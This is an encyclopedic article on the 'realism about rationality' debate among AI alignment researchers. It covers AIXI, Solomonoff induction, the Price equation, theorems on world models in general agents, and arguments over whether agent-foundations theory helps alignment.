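# "Realism about rationality" and the dispute over whether intelligence has a simple formal core

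## Ngo's 2018 post and the ideal agents it questioned

Realism about rationality is the view that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory, much as motion does. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named the view in a September 2018 post on the web forum LessWrong, and wrote as a sceptic of it. A physicist can say in a few equations what momentum is and how it will change. The question is whether someone could describe good reasoning as briefly, for people, animals and machines alike, or whether reasoning consists of many separate tricks that happen to work together, so that no short account of it exists.

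Ngo raised the question because it affected what researchers should work on. In 2018, people working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) disagreed about whether to look for such a theory first. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* describes the debate as part of a longer argument over the value of one institute's theoretical work, and says the participants disagree even on what they are debating.

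### Two research camps in 2018

That institute was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the centre of a field called agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical understanding of agents, or systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein made the case for this field in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They argued that where a mistake could be catastrophic, extensive testing and a gut feeling that the system will keep working are not enough. Engineers also need to know exactly what problem the system should solve and why this particular system solves it.

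Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to search the full tree of possible moves. Nobody can build that tree, but the idea gave programmers the concepts they needed to see why a practical shortcut might work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal solution for general intelligence, and called this part of their agenda "highly reliable agent designs".

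By late 2018 MIRI was calling its aim "deconfusion". In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explained this as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse a student today. MIRI expected its results to help the builders of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability across the board) see the problem clearly, but not to tell them directly how to build an aligned one. It was less interested in making existing systems more robust, because Soares thought an AGI built on similar principles would remain too opaque to align.

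Prosaic alignment starts from those existing systems. Paul Christiano, who named the approach, thought developers might build AGI using known machine-learning methods and more computing power, without learning anything new about how intelligence works. They would probably train such a system by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error guided by a reward signal, and nobody knew how to make it do what people want instead of raising some easily measured score. Researchers could start on that problem immediately. In 2016 Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at only "more than 10%", but he argued that any other kind of AGI would probably use many of the same techniques. He also argued that alignment work matters most if AGI comes soon, when it is also most likely to be prosaic. Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that a deeper understanding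 of intelligence had to come first.

### Bayesian agents, from a toy case to AIXI

The best-developed theories of rational agency concern agents with unlimited computing power. The basic example is the Bayesian agent, which holds a set of hypotheses about the world and gives each a probability. When it observes something, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each probability by the chance of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability.

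Where the first probabilities come from is left open by that definition. Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer in the 1960s: treat every hypothesis as a computer program, and give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. Each additional bit halves the weight, which turns the old preference for simple explanations into a number. The formal definition, in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), assigns to a string of data x the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

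$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Replacing U with another universal machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor.

For example, suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, the first a program of 3 bits and the second a program of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. Action A gives a reward of 3 if the first hypothesis is true, and action B gives a reward of 9 if the second is true. Otherwise, each gives nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for A and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for B, so the agent takes A.

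Suppose the agent first observes something that had probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and was certain under the second. The products are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. Action A is now worth 2 and action B is worth 3, so the agent switches to B. The example also shows why such an agent explores without being programmed to be curious. Before it looks, it expects to make this observation with probability 0.6 and then get 3 from B. With probability 0.4 it will see something else, which rules out the second hypothesis and guarantees 3 from A. Looking first is therefore worth 3 on average, compared with 2.4 for acting without looking, so the agent would give up as much as 0.6 to look first.

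AIXI is this agent with the two hypotheses replaced by all computable environments. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, proposed it in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its action rule in one line. With the sum over programs set apart under the name W, the rule is:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_k + \dots + r_m)\; W$$

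$$W = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- k is the current cycle and m the last cycle of the agent's life.
- a is an action, and e is what the environment returns in the same cycle: an observation together with a reward r. The subscript 1:m marks the whole sequence from the first cycle to the last.
- q is a program that might be the environment, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is the universal machine that runs it.
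- max picks the action with the best prospects, Σ adds up over possibilities, and arg max returns the winning action itself instead of its value.

The rule is easiest to read from the right. W is the total weight of all programs that, given the agent's actions, output exactly this sequence of observations and rewards. The sequence includes everything that has already happened, so AIXI learns by dropping programs that contradict the past. The bracket is the total reward still to come in that imagined future. The alternating max and Σ then work backwards from the end of life to the present, taking a maximum wherever the agent will choose and an average wherever the environment will respond. The weights need no rescaling, since dividing them all by the same number would not change which action scores highest. Chance needs no special treatment either. A coin-tossing environment is a family of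 programs, each with its own run of heads and tails written in, and one toss eliminates half of the family's weight, much as the 0.5 did in the toy case.

No computer can carry this out. The sum in W runs over infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing the next symbol. Turing's result on the halting problem shows that no general method can identify those programs. Hutter describes AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that a machine could produce better and better guesses at the right action but could never confirm that it had found it. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments, using Solomonoff's weights. Other agents can earn more in particular environments, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*.

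MIRI's researchers took AIXI as a starting point, though they knew it had gaps. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls it both a foil and an inspiration. AIXI stands outside its world, like someone playing a video game. It is also larger than anything in that world, since its environments are computable and AIXI is not. A real agent is a small part of the world it reasons about. But Demski and Garrabrant felt that they really understood how an agent like AIXI works, and they wanted to understand agents inside the world as well as that.

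### Momentum and fitness

Ngo doubted that such an understanding was possible, and compared intelligence with two other scientific concepts to explain why. Momentum has precise equations, and physicists can prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as essential to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo did not expect further research to produce one, because it would have to cover nearly the whole organism, its genes and its surroundings. In Ngo's account, rationality realists expect intelligence to resemble momentum, while Ngo expected it to resemble fitness. The name "realism about rationality" alludes to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, though Abram Demski later objected that the word "realism" had no clear meaning here.

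The post lists nine ideas that seem natural to someone with this mindset. Three are about intelligence: that a "simple yet powerful" theoretical framework describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general; that there is an ideal decision theory; and that AGI will very likely be an agent.

Three more are about belief. The first is that Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data) are foundational for the theory of knowledge, as they are for Solomonoff's prior. The second is that there is an objectively right degree of confidence in a proposition given a body of evidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Including such reasoners makes the idea much stronger than anything in the toy case, where 2/3 was the right answer for an agent that was given its prior and could do all the calculations. The third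 is that Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to humans. Under the theorem, if two Bayesian agents start from the same prior and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal.

The remaining ideas extend to morality. Realists find it natural to think that morality is quite like mathematics, in that some types of moral reasoning are simply correct. They also find it natural to define what humanity should want by an idealised process of reflection, as Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI did with "coherent extrapolated volition", and to expect that process to reach much the same result whatever its arbitrary details. And they think it is really bad to have contradictory preferences or beliefs, even for a person who skilfully avoids the bets and trades through which others could exploit the contradictions.

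Hutter offers AIXI, which fits on one line, as a complete formal theory of rational intelligence, while granting that any model of human intelligence will probably be messy. Ngo wrote that AIXI does not count because it is a brute-force approach, just as physics does not count as a simple yet powerful description of biology. The laws of physics may govern every molecule in a frog and still be of no use to a zoologist who wants to know how frogs find mates. Hutter's equation therefore does not answer Ngo's doubt, which was about whether a theory could be both short and informative about minds with limited capacity for thought.

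Ngo did not prove that no such theory exists. Ngo wrote that the post was mainly meant to explain a position rather than justify it, and did not say that all nine ideas were false. Given the historical record, Ngo was fairly optimistic about using mathematics to describe things in general, but thought intelligent thought a less promising subject than most. The main reason was that human and animal brains are messy, as are human concepts and inferences, and so are neural networks, the nearest thing to a copy that anyone has built. Ngo conceded that messy human intelligence copes with many domains for which it never evolved, which favours the realist, but replied that an animal can also thrive in a new habitat without this making fitness easy to formalise. The reply weakens the objection but adds no evidence for Ngo's side, and the case as a whole rests on analogy.

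A conversation about ethics prompted the post. Ngo had said that evolution left people with a jumble of moral intuitions, and that it was fine to accept some contradictions among them. A friend objected that people can't just accept a contradiction, any more than they can adopt the intuition that 51 is prime as an axiom (it is 3 × 17). Ngo answered that morality is more like taste in food, where people may want their tastes to be consistent but may ignore that wish when the tastes are strong enough. The friend then argued that if Ngo were scaled up to a brain orders of magnitude bigger, such a contradiction would break its thinking. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be "weirdly modular", as humans are, so describing it as having "beliefs" would still be a rough approximation, and that there may be no canonical way to "scale me up".

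That remark has wider implications than the rest of the exchange. If a mind can grow in several directions, and the resulting larger minds disagree, then there is no single answer to what a person would want or believe with far more intelligence, and extrapolated volition refers to nothing definite. AIXI avoids this problem only because Hutter defined it at the limit from the start, rather than by extending an existing mind. Ngo came to see this as the central issue. In 2020 he restated the disagreement as one about how much we can learn about real AGIs from the limiting case of intelligence. He later moved close to the view that his post had criticised.

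### An earlier form of the question

Ngo learned only after writing the post that others had explored a similar idea eight years earlier. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) asked whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, or must combine many special-case solutions. They wanted the answer for forecasting. If intelligence is more intelligible, human-level AI is more likely to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and people are more likely to be able to design a system transparent enough to be demonstrably safe.

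Salamon and colleagues noted that a learning algorithm which eventually predicts any data source as well as any computable rival fits in 100 lines of Python, provided that it has infinite computing power. This leaves open whether anything as general can run on real hardware. The "no free lunch" theorems count against intelligibility: on finite data, one algorithm can beat another only by being better tuned to its surroundings, so general intelligence requires a world with pervasive regularities. The biological evidence in favour included the correlation between brain size and intelligence, which suggests that evolution could increase intelligence by adding more of the same tissue, and the separate evolution of complex learning in cephalopods, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. On the other side, humans navigate superbly but struggle with long mental arithmetic, as one would expect if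 they were using specialised abilities for new tasks. The history of AI was also mixed, with some advances coming from general methods and others from special tricks. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence "weakly" favoured intelligibility. Among the ways to improve on that evidence, they listed research into practical approximations of AIXI, the agent that Ngo later set aside.

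## Whether a simple theory of intelligence exists

Ngo doubted that a simple theory of intelligence exists. *Something like realism about rationality* contrasts this with the position of Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who mainly doubted that such a theory would help align an AI system. Ngo's most thorough opponent on whether the theory exists was Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who replied in the comments on Ngo's post and later wrote a long review of it. Kosoy did not accept every idea on Ngo's list, but thought the mindset "mostly correct" and the objections to it "mostly wrong".

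### Occam's razor and the tower of sciences

Kosoy's argument starts from Occam's razor, the rule that people should prefer simple theories to complex ones that fit the evidence equally well. The simplest theory that fits may still be complex. Nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa, for example, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all the continents in the universe. A theory of planets in general can be much simpler and still predict which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely. A theory of the Earth has to be longer because it must also specify which planet is meant.

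The sciences therefore form a hierarchy, with fundamental physics at the bottom and biology, psychology and economics higher up. Each level covers a narrower set of phenomena than the one below, so it is messier. Scientists still use mathematics at every level, but their higher-level models are less accurate or have more parameters, which they measure directly or work out from the level below. Scientists also use knowledge of higher levels to understand lower ones. For example, physicists needed to understand everyday matter before they could understand atoms.

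Kosoy pictured rationality as a tower of theories, with the most general at the bottom. The foundation includes Solomonoff induction, AIXI and complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires. Whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, hardly depends on the type of computer, so it belongs in the foundation. An exact limit such as n³ steps does depend on the machine, so it belongs a floor higher. The details of the hardware, sensors, goals and surroundings add further floors. The human brain is near the top, as one particular mind among many possible ones, and is full of evolutionary accidents. Kosoy would expect it to be messy, so its messiness is only weak evidence about the foundation.

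Kosoy argued that the foundation should be simple because rationality is even more fundamental than physics, as people use it to find the correct theory of physics. Another commenter objected that the world is physical, and that everything else is just a model for getting around in it. Kosoy replied that physics is also a set of models, and that Occam's razor applies to models. One could even call Solomonoff induction the ultimate physical law, because it generates every other law anyone could discover, though at present it would be hopelessly impractical.

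Ngo found this argument somewhat persuasive but did not think a tool for understanding simple things had to be simple itself. People can use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, although mathematics is far more complex. Ngo admitted that Kosoy would probably find this reply unsatisfactory, but it does expose a gap in the argument, since people may need rationality before they can discover physics even if rationality takes longer to describe than physics does. A later critic added that infinitely many short, elegant sets of rules do not fit the world, and that physicists found the ones that do by experiment. These objections weaken the claim that rationality is fundamental more than they weaken Kosoy's point about Africa.

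### Why Ngo made scepticism the default

Besides the messiness of brains and neural networks, Ngo cited human reasoning, most of which is nothing like a mathematical proof. People link vague concepts and notice useful patterns, and nobody is close to formalising how they do it. Kosoy thought this argument confused a process with a description of it, since a learning algorithm can be understood mathematically without representing the mathematics itself. Ngo agreed, but still took the failure to formalise the main component of human reasoning as some evidence that it can't be done. The evidence is modest, since every subject that people have formalised was once unformalised.

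Ngo also thought the burden of proof lay with the realists: "why should intelligence be formalisable? Most things aren't!" On this view, a sceptic doesn't need a rival theory, just as an atheist doesn't need a rival god. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who said he naturally thought like a realist, replied that people do write essays arguing for atheism, and that someone could write one for Ngo's side. Whether most things resist formalisation depends on which things are counted. If coastlines and wars count, Ngo is right. Kosoy would count only general subjects such as heat and computation, which have been formalised much more successfully.

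### Fitness and the Price equation

Kosoy thought that Ngo's main example was simply wrong. Fitness is the expected number of an organism's descendants, and biologists study evolution with mathematical models all the time. Filan mentioned the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here w is an individual's fitness, z is the value of some trait, and a bar marks an average over the population. Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average value from one generation to the next. The covariance measures how much fitness and the trait vary together. The last term accounts for any difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, and is zero if offspring inherit the trait exactly.

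Suppose a population has two equally common types, with fitness w of 1 and 3, which breed true. Let z be 1 for the fitter type and 0 for the other, so that z̄ is the fitter type's share. Average fitness is 2. The covariance of w and z is the average of w × z, which is 1.5, minus the product of their averages, 2 × 0.5 = 1, which leaves 0.5. Dividing by average fitness gives a change in z̄ of 0.25, so the fitter type rises from 50% to 75% in one generation. A head count gives the same answer, since 50 individuals of each type leave 50 and 150 offspring, and 150 out of 200 is 75%.

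Kosoy can point out that the equation is short and exact, and that it works for beetles, bacteria or single genes without any information about their bodies. Biologists have also built on it. Abram Demski gave the example of kin selection, the theory of why animals help their relatives. But the equation takes the number of offspring as given. To explain why the fitter type leaves three, a biologist would have to study its anatomy, genes and surroundings, which Ngo had said no simple equation could capture. Ngo himself drew the parallel with intelligence, which anyone can define as expected performance on a broad range of tasks. That definition gives a way to measure intelligence but no model of how it works. Kosoy was looking for a theory of intelligence comparable to the equation, whereas Ngo wanted one that explained how intelligence works.

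### Birds, cars and codes

Ngo thought the two of them might agree here. An abstract theory of evolution can predict that species evolve faster when predators are present, or that sexual reproduction helps a species adapt to new environments. But it doesn't help anyone build "better birds", which is analogous to what AI developers are trying to do. Ngo expected an abstract theory of intelligence to produce similar generalities, such as that agents do better with more computing power and worse when other agents oppose them. These generalities are of little use for safety.

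Kosoy emphatically disagreed, arguing that improving a bird means modifying a complicated system that nobody designed, whereas someone building a bird-like thing from scratch might well need a theory of self-sustaining, self-replicating machines. Kosoy's clearer example was cars, which engineers build using mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics. They need theory especially if the cars must not explode, because explosions may be too rare to show up in affordable tests. Theory is useful even when the machine is not simple, since a gravitational-wave detector is much more complex than a car and its builders need at least as much theory.

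Kosoy's best example was cryptography. People have used secret codes since ancient times, but in the 1930s there was still almost no theory of them. Claude Shannon later supplied one that ignored limits on computing power. Cryptographers have since shown that many different protocols are secure if a small number of mathematical conjectures are true, although a sceptic in the 1960s could have called the subject too messy for theory to matter. The guarantees depend on those conjectures, so researchers can concentrate on testing them instead of checking every protocol from scratch. Kosoy hoped for practical AI algorithms with guarantees of the same kind.

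Another commenter added that aircraft designers never had to understand most of how a bird works, and that an aircraft can be simpler and more reliable than a bird. But people design aircraft and codes part by part, so they can choose designs that suit the theory. Developers train neural networks instead, and the result may have a structure that no theory was made to describe.

### Better algorithms can be more complicated

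One reader had shared Kosoy's view until Ngo's post caused what the reader called "a crisis of faith". The reader pointed to algorithms for multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for matrices with n rows, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8 steps, for a factor of about 7, and a far more complicated one takes about n^2.4, for a factor of about 5.3. The reader argued that if better algorithms are more complicated even for a clean mathematical problem, a very good algorithm for intelligence might be very complicated.

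Kosoy answered that matrix multiplication probably fits one of two cases. In the first, mathematicians can find and understand an algorithm that reaches or approaches the best possible exponent, and prove it optimal. In the second, the algorithms get more complicated without limit as the exponent falls, finding the next one becomes intractable, and mathematicians can prove this. Either way, people would understand how hard the problem is, and Kosoy expected the same of intelligence. If its algorithms get endlessly more complicated, AGI is probably further away, because evolution's search used enormous resources that people cannot easily match. A theory could still define intelligence and predict how it depends on program length and available computing power.

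This reply concedes a lot, because in the second case the simple theory would only explain why intelligent programs are complicated, and the programs themselves would remain as opaque as Ngo feared. Kosoy also assumed that whichever case is true has a proof short enough for people to find, which is close to the point in dispute. The objector replied that machine learning can easily find a program that works well but is long and hard to prove anything about. Kosoy attributed this difficulty to the field's youth, and noted that people built cannons before Newton's mechanics and engines before thermodynamics. Computational learning theory, which studies when a program that learns from examples will do well on new ones, already gives guarantees for some algorithms. Ngo counted that theory as evidence for realism but did not think it had been important to deep learning's success. Kosoy claimed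 only a minor role for it, citing deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action and adapts an older method that does have guarantees.

### Planets and start-ups

A commenter called Viliam defended the realists with a story about two groups of early astronomers. Group A thinks the planets must follow a simple rule and guesses that they move in circles. Group B thinks nature is too complicated for any simple rule. Group A is wrong about the circles and has to add epicycles (smaller circles on top of the main ones), then abandon circles altogether. Viliam still thought the right answer would come from Group A's heirs, because Group B "has no energy to move forward".

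Ngo replied that planetary motion is unusually easy to formalise, and that astronomers can only observe it. A fairer comparison would be sociologists asking what makes people happy, or investors asking what makes start-ups succeed. Group B can make progress on such questions by trying things out, while Group A may spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Another commenter supported Ngo with a well-known experiment on jam, which popular psychology turned into a general law that too much choice puts buyers off. Supermarkets have run thousands of tests and found that the effect depends on the product, the location and the time of year.

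The realists answered that planetary motion looked easy to formalise only after someone had done it, and that the study of computation, perhaps the subject most closely related to intelligence, was a major success for Group A. Neither side's comparisons are independent evidence, because each side chose cases that already resembled its own picture of intelligence.

### A theorem about general agents

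A more recent result allows a better test than analogies do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent can pursue many different goals without learning how its environment works. Their proof applies to every sufficiently capable agent of a certain kind, whatever its design or training. The term "world model" is used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly to mean an estimate of the probability that taking a given action in one state will lead to a given next state.

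Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the current state completely and does not act at random.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the depth.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is the failure rate.

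It follows that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out an estimate P̂ whose error is at most:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the probability P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, success at depth 51 determines P to within 0.1, and success at depth 5,001 determines it to within 0.01. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one must reach depth 101 for the same precision of 0.1.

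The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of attempts, and the agent must choose a goal for its next ten attempts, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. "More than" is the better choice at r = 6, with a 65% chance of success, but "at most" is better at r = 7, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches at 7, and an observer who sees the switch can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. A less reliable agent may switch a little early or late, which widens the range of probabilities consistent with its choices.

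Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents with only immediate goals. Such an agent can be optimal while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. They then tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every level of training, their agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent mastered deeper goals.

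*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random and cannot see the whole state, but it also shows how much the result depends on the choice of goals. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would reveal nothing. Cifuentes noticed that when the state is hidden, an agent can do as well as possible on the test goals by choosing its first action carefully and then moving at random, so it only has to understand which bet is more likely to win. Cifuentes suspected that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

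*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether realistic agents meet the main assumption. Lu and colleagues considered agents that choose each action from the current state and goal alone, and proved that any imperfect agent of this kind will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. In practice, an agent may know the steps it relies on, such as logging in to a website, and be completely wrong about the rest. They therefore offer guarantees for single transitions, where the error has one term that shrinks as 1/n and another for the failure rate. An agent with such uneven competence is closer to Ngo's "weirdly modular" minds than to an agent that is good at everything.

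Still, an agent may not need much variety in its training. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracted an accurate model of a simulated arm from an agent trained on only four goals for the position of the arm's fingertip. A new controller trained entirely inside that model did almost as well as possible on three unfamiliar goals.

Kosoy had predicted theorems of this sort, which apply to all possible minds, whatever their individual quirks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result as a reason to build world models for language-model agents. The result is stronger than its best-known predecessor, the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises as the claim that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem could be a rule that takes the same action in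 every state.

Their own theorem is still far from a theory of intelligence. It would hold even for an agent that was just a giant table listing the right action for every goal and history, so it cannot explain how agents learn or find good actions with limited time and memory. Richens and colleagues add that it does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. It also does not show that capable agents are Bayesian, since it assumes only that they succeed. And the model that an observer recovers is only as simple as the environment. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the model consists of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, though many may be zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder.

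## Whether alignment research needs such a theory

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, responded in 2018 to Ngo's doubts about a simple theory. He said he did not believe in "a true rationality out there in the world", a true decision theory, or even a true notion of intelligence. He did this work anyway because he was still confused about whatever people use those words to describe, and AI safety seemed "fairly hopeless" to him while the confusion was so deep.

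Demski returned to the post in 2020 and called it a straw man. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and that this hardly affected whether people should study it. Biologists cannot write down the fitness function of a beetle, yet the theory of evolution explains why so many different animals have so much in common. Demski compared MIRI's researchers to people telling biologists that they should want to invent the theory of evolution, and the critics to people answering that biologists don't need to know about it.

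### Building blindly

Demski thought developers might be able to make AI more capable "blindly", by adding computing power and collecting tricks that work, somewhat as evolution did, though progress might also stall. Either way, he thought people would need to understand intelligence better before they could align such a system with high confidence. He admitted that the same understanding might speed up the development of more capable AI.

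On this view, high confidence does not require exact prediction. Demski borrowed his standard from computer security, where a good argument depends on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. People who protect a network rarely have an exact model of the attackers, and a defence that needs one is less secure. Fewer assumptions are better because the risks add up. If each assumption independently has a 99% chance of being true, there is about a 95% chance that five are all true, but only about a 60% chance that fifty are.

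### Shah's argument from abstraction

Rohin Shah wondered why MIRI's researchers seemed so confident that their work would help. They appeared to believe that people could learn much more about ideal agents, that this knowledge would let them build AI systems they understood better, and that it would arrive in time to affect real systems. Shah agreed that there was more to learn and partly agreed that it would help, but did not expect it to come in time. Demski was also pessimistic about the timing. He worked as if there would be enough time because he saw even less hope without the theory and thought that was where he could contribute most.

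Shah's deeper doubt came from how groups of people build complicated things. They rely on abstractions, which let someone use a component without thinking about what is inside it. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can assume that the result is the sum. In C, the programmer must remember that a large sum may overflow the space reserved for it, but can still ignore how the chip adds two bits. Large groups can stack many such layers only if each one is reliable, because explaining every exception to colleagues takes too long. Engineers could not have built search engines without logic gates, the basic components of a chip, but it would be very hard to explain a search engine in terms of logic gates alone.

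Shah concluded that people can build many layers of abstraction only on theories that give extremely precise and accurate predictions. A vaguer theory is still useful for things it bears on directly. For example, one sentence about natural selection can explain why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But a biologist who wants to know how antidepressants work would learn more by studying animals that take them than by working out what makes animals evolutionarily fit.

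Shah expected any theory of rationality to be relatively imprecise. As Shah understood the plan, MIRI would develop a theory, AI researchers would use it to change how they do machine learning, and the new methods would produce a safe AGI. Researchers might learn something about machine learning from an imprecise theory, but Shah doubted that they could use it to draw reliable conclusions about the resulting AGI. If MIRI meant to do without machine learning, Shah wanted to know when its theory would account for how much computation is needed. Shah held these views only with "weak confidence".

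The argument is also a problem for the standard Demski takes from computer security. His few assumptions must be about the system people actually build, and nobody can be very sure of those assumptions if the underlying theory is imprecise.

Conceptual work on machine-learning safety is also imprecise, but Shah exempted it because it is directly about existing systems, so a single imprecise layer may be enough. Shah also exempted one of MIRI's examples of deconfusion, which addressed the common remark that people could just unplug a dangerous AGI, because it bears directly on AGI safety. Most of MIRI's theoretical work seemed to Shah less directly relevant. Shah conceded that even a loose theory becomes more valuable if people have to get everything right the first time, since they have fewer chances to learn from experience.

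### Building on loose theories

Daniel Filan thought people build on loose theories all the time. Theories of management are crude, but Filan cited a study in which management advice substantially raised the productivity of companies in developing countries. Filan also thought the founders of the United States had built something valuable with their theory of liberty, even though it was too incomplete to produce a government that would reliably keep to its principles. Shah replied that an imprecise theory allows people to build one level above it, as they had in these examples.

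Filan's other reply was that although every extra layer adds requirements that can fail, people can design for failure if they know how large the errors are likely to be. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors break, because the layers above allow for a certain number of faults. A mathematical theory of rationality might come with error bars that make similar allowances possible. Shah agreed that error bars would help but doubted that they would be narrow enough to be useful. Existing theories of how well deep learning handles new cases gave no tight bounds for its main successes. Filan also thought that deep learning was the layer most in need of theory, so the two disagreed mainly about whether anyone could supply it.

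Before answering Filan, Shah had put the argument about abstraction to Demski and suggested that the crux of their larger disagreement was whether there is a theory of rationality "sufficiently precise to build hierarchies of abstraction". Shah guessed that there was not, and thought Demski would guess that there was. Demski agreed that this question was the crux.

That was odd, since Demski had begun by saying that his case hardly depended on how real rationality was. The two meant different things by "real". Shah thought that if rationality wasn't real, its best theory would be about as exact as the theory of liberalism, or historians' explanations of why England industrialised first. Demski was thinking of population genetics. Its models make false assumptions, such as generations that never overlap and perfectly random mating, but they are mathematical, and biologists have built further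 theories on them. When Filan spelled out Shah's version, Demski rejected it but agreed that it would make a big difference if true.

Demski suggested Ngo should have contrasted momentum with the bystander effect, a finding from social psychology that people are less likely to help when others are present. Demski was on the realists' side by that test, although he expected a less exact theory than Filan did, who hoped for one about as neat as electromagnetism. Shah came to think the post would have been better without the fitness example.

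### Rice's map of the disagreement

Later in 2020 Issa Rice tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about. Rice considered a strong claim, that agent foundations is the most important technical research in alignment and that neglecting it would be disastrous. The case for this claim has the form A and (B or (C and D) or E). A "precise" theory is one that can support at least two further layers, as Shah required. Neither Shah nor Demski went through the letters one by one, but their comments suggest these answers:

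| | Claim | Shah | Demski |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Research on machine-learning safety is not promising | False | True |
| B | Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI | False, if the theory is as far from real systems as MIRI's | True |
| C | People can find a precise theory of rationality | Probably false | True, if something like population genetics is precise enough |
| D | People can use that precise theory to help align AGI | Plausible, if C were true | True |
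| E | People can find a precise theory that predicts what any agent will do | Probably false | False, except for rough predictions |

E requires more of a theory than C does. Under C, people could use the theory to build one agent they understood from the ground up, by whatever method they liked. Under E, they could predict roughly how any agent they were given would behave, including an opaque neural network. Demski expected people to be able to build agents from the ground up eventually, but thought nobody could be sure exactly what a learning system would learn from a complex problem.

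If Shah's answers are right, the strong case fails because A is false. It would fail even if A were true, because B, C and E are also false. If Demski's answers are right, the strong case succeeds through B alone, and also through C and D together.

Belief in a precise theory is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the case. It is not necessary because someone who accepts A and B can reject C, which is roughly what Demski seemed to be doing in 2018. It is not sufficient because a realist who thinks machine-learning safety is going well still rejects A. A realist can also reject D, as Daniel Dewey of the funder Open Philanthropy did in effect when he objected that AIXI and Solomonoff induction, though precise, did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

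E presumably doesn't let us do without C, because a precise theory of every agent would include a precise theory of rational ones. Only B would let us do without C, and Shah's argument about layers is mainly against B. Rice noted that settling the dispute might require answering all five questions. For instance, if A and C are true but B and D are false, the outcome depends on E.

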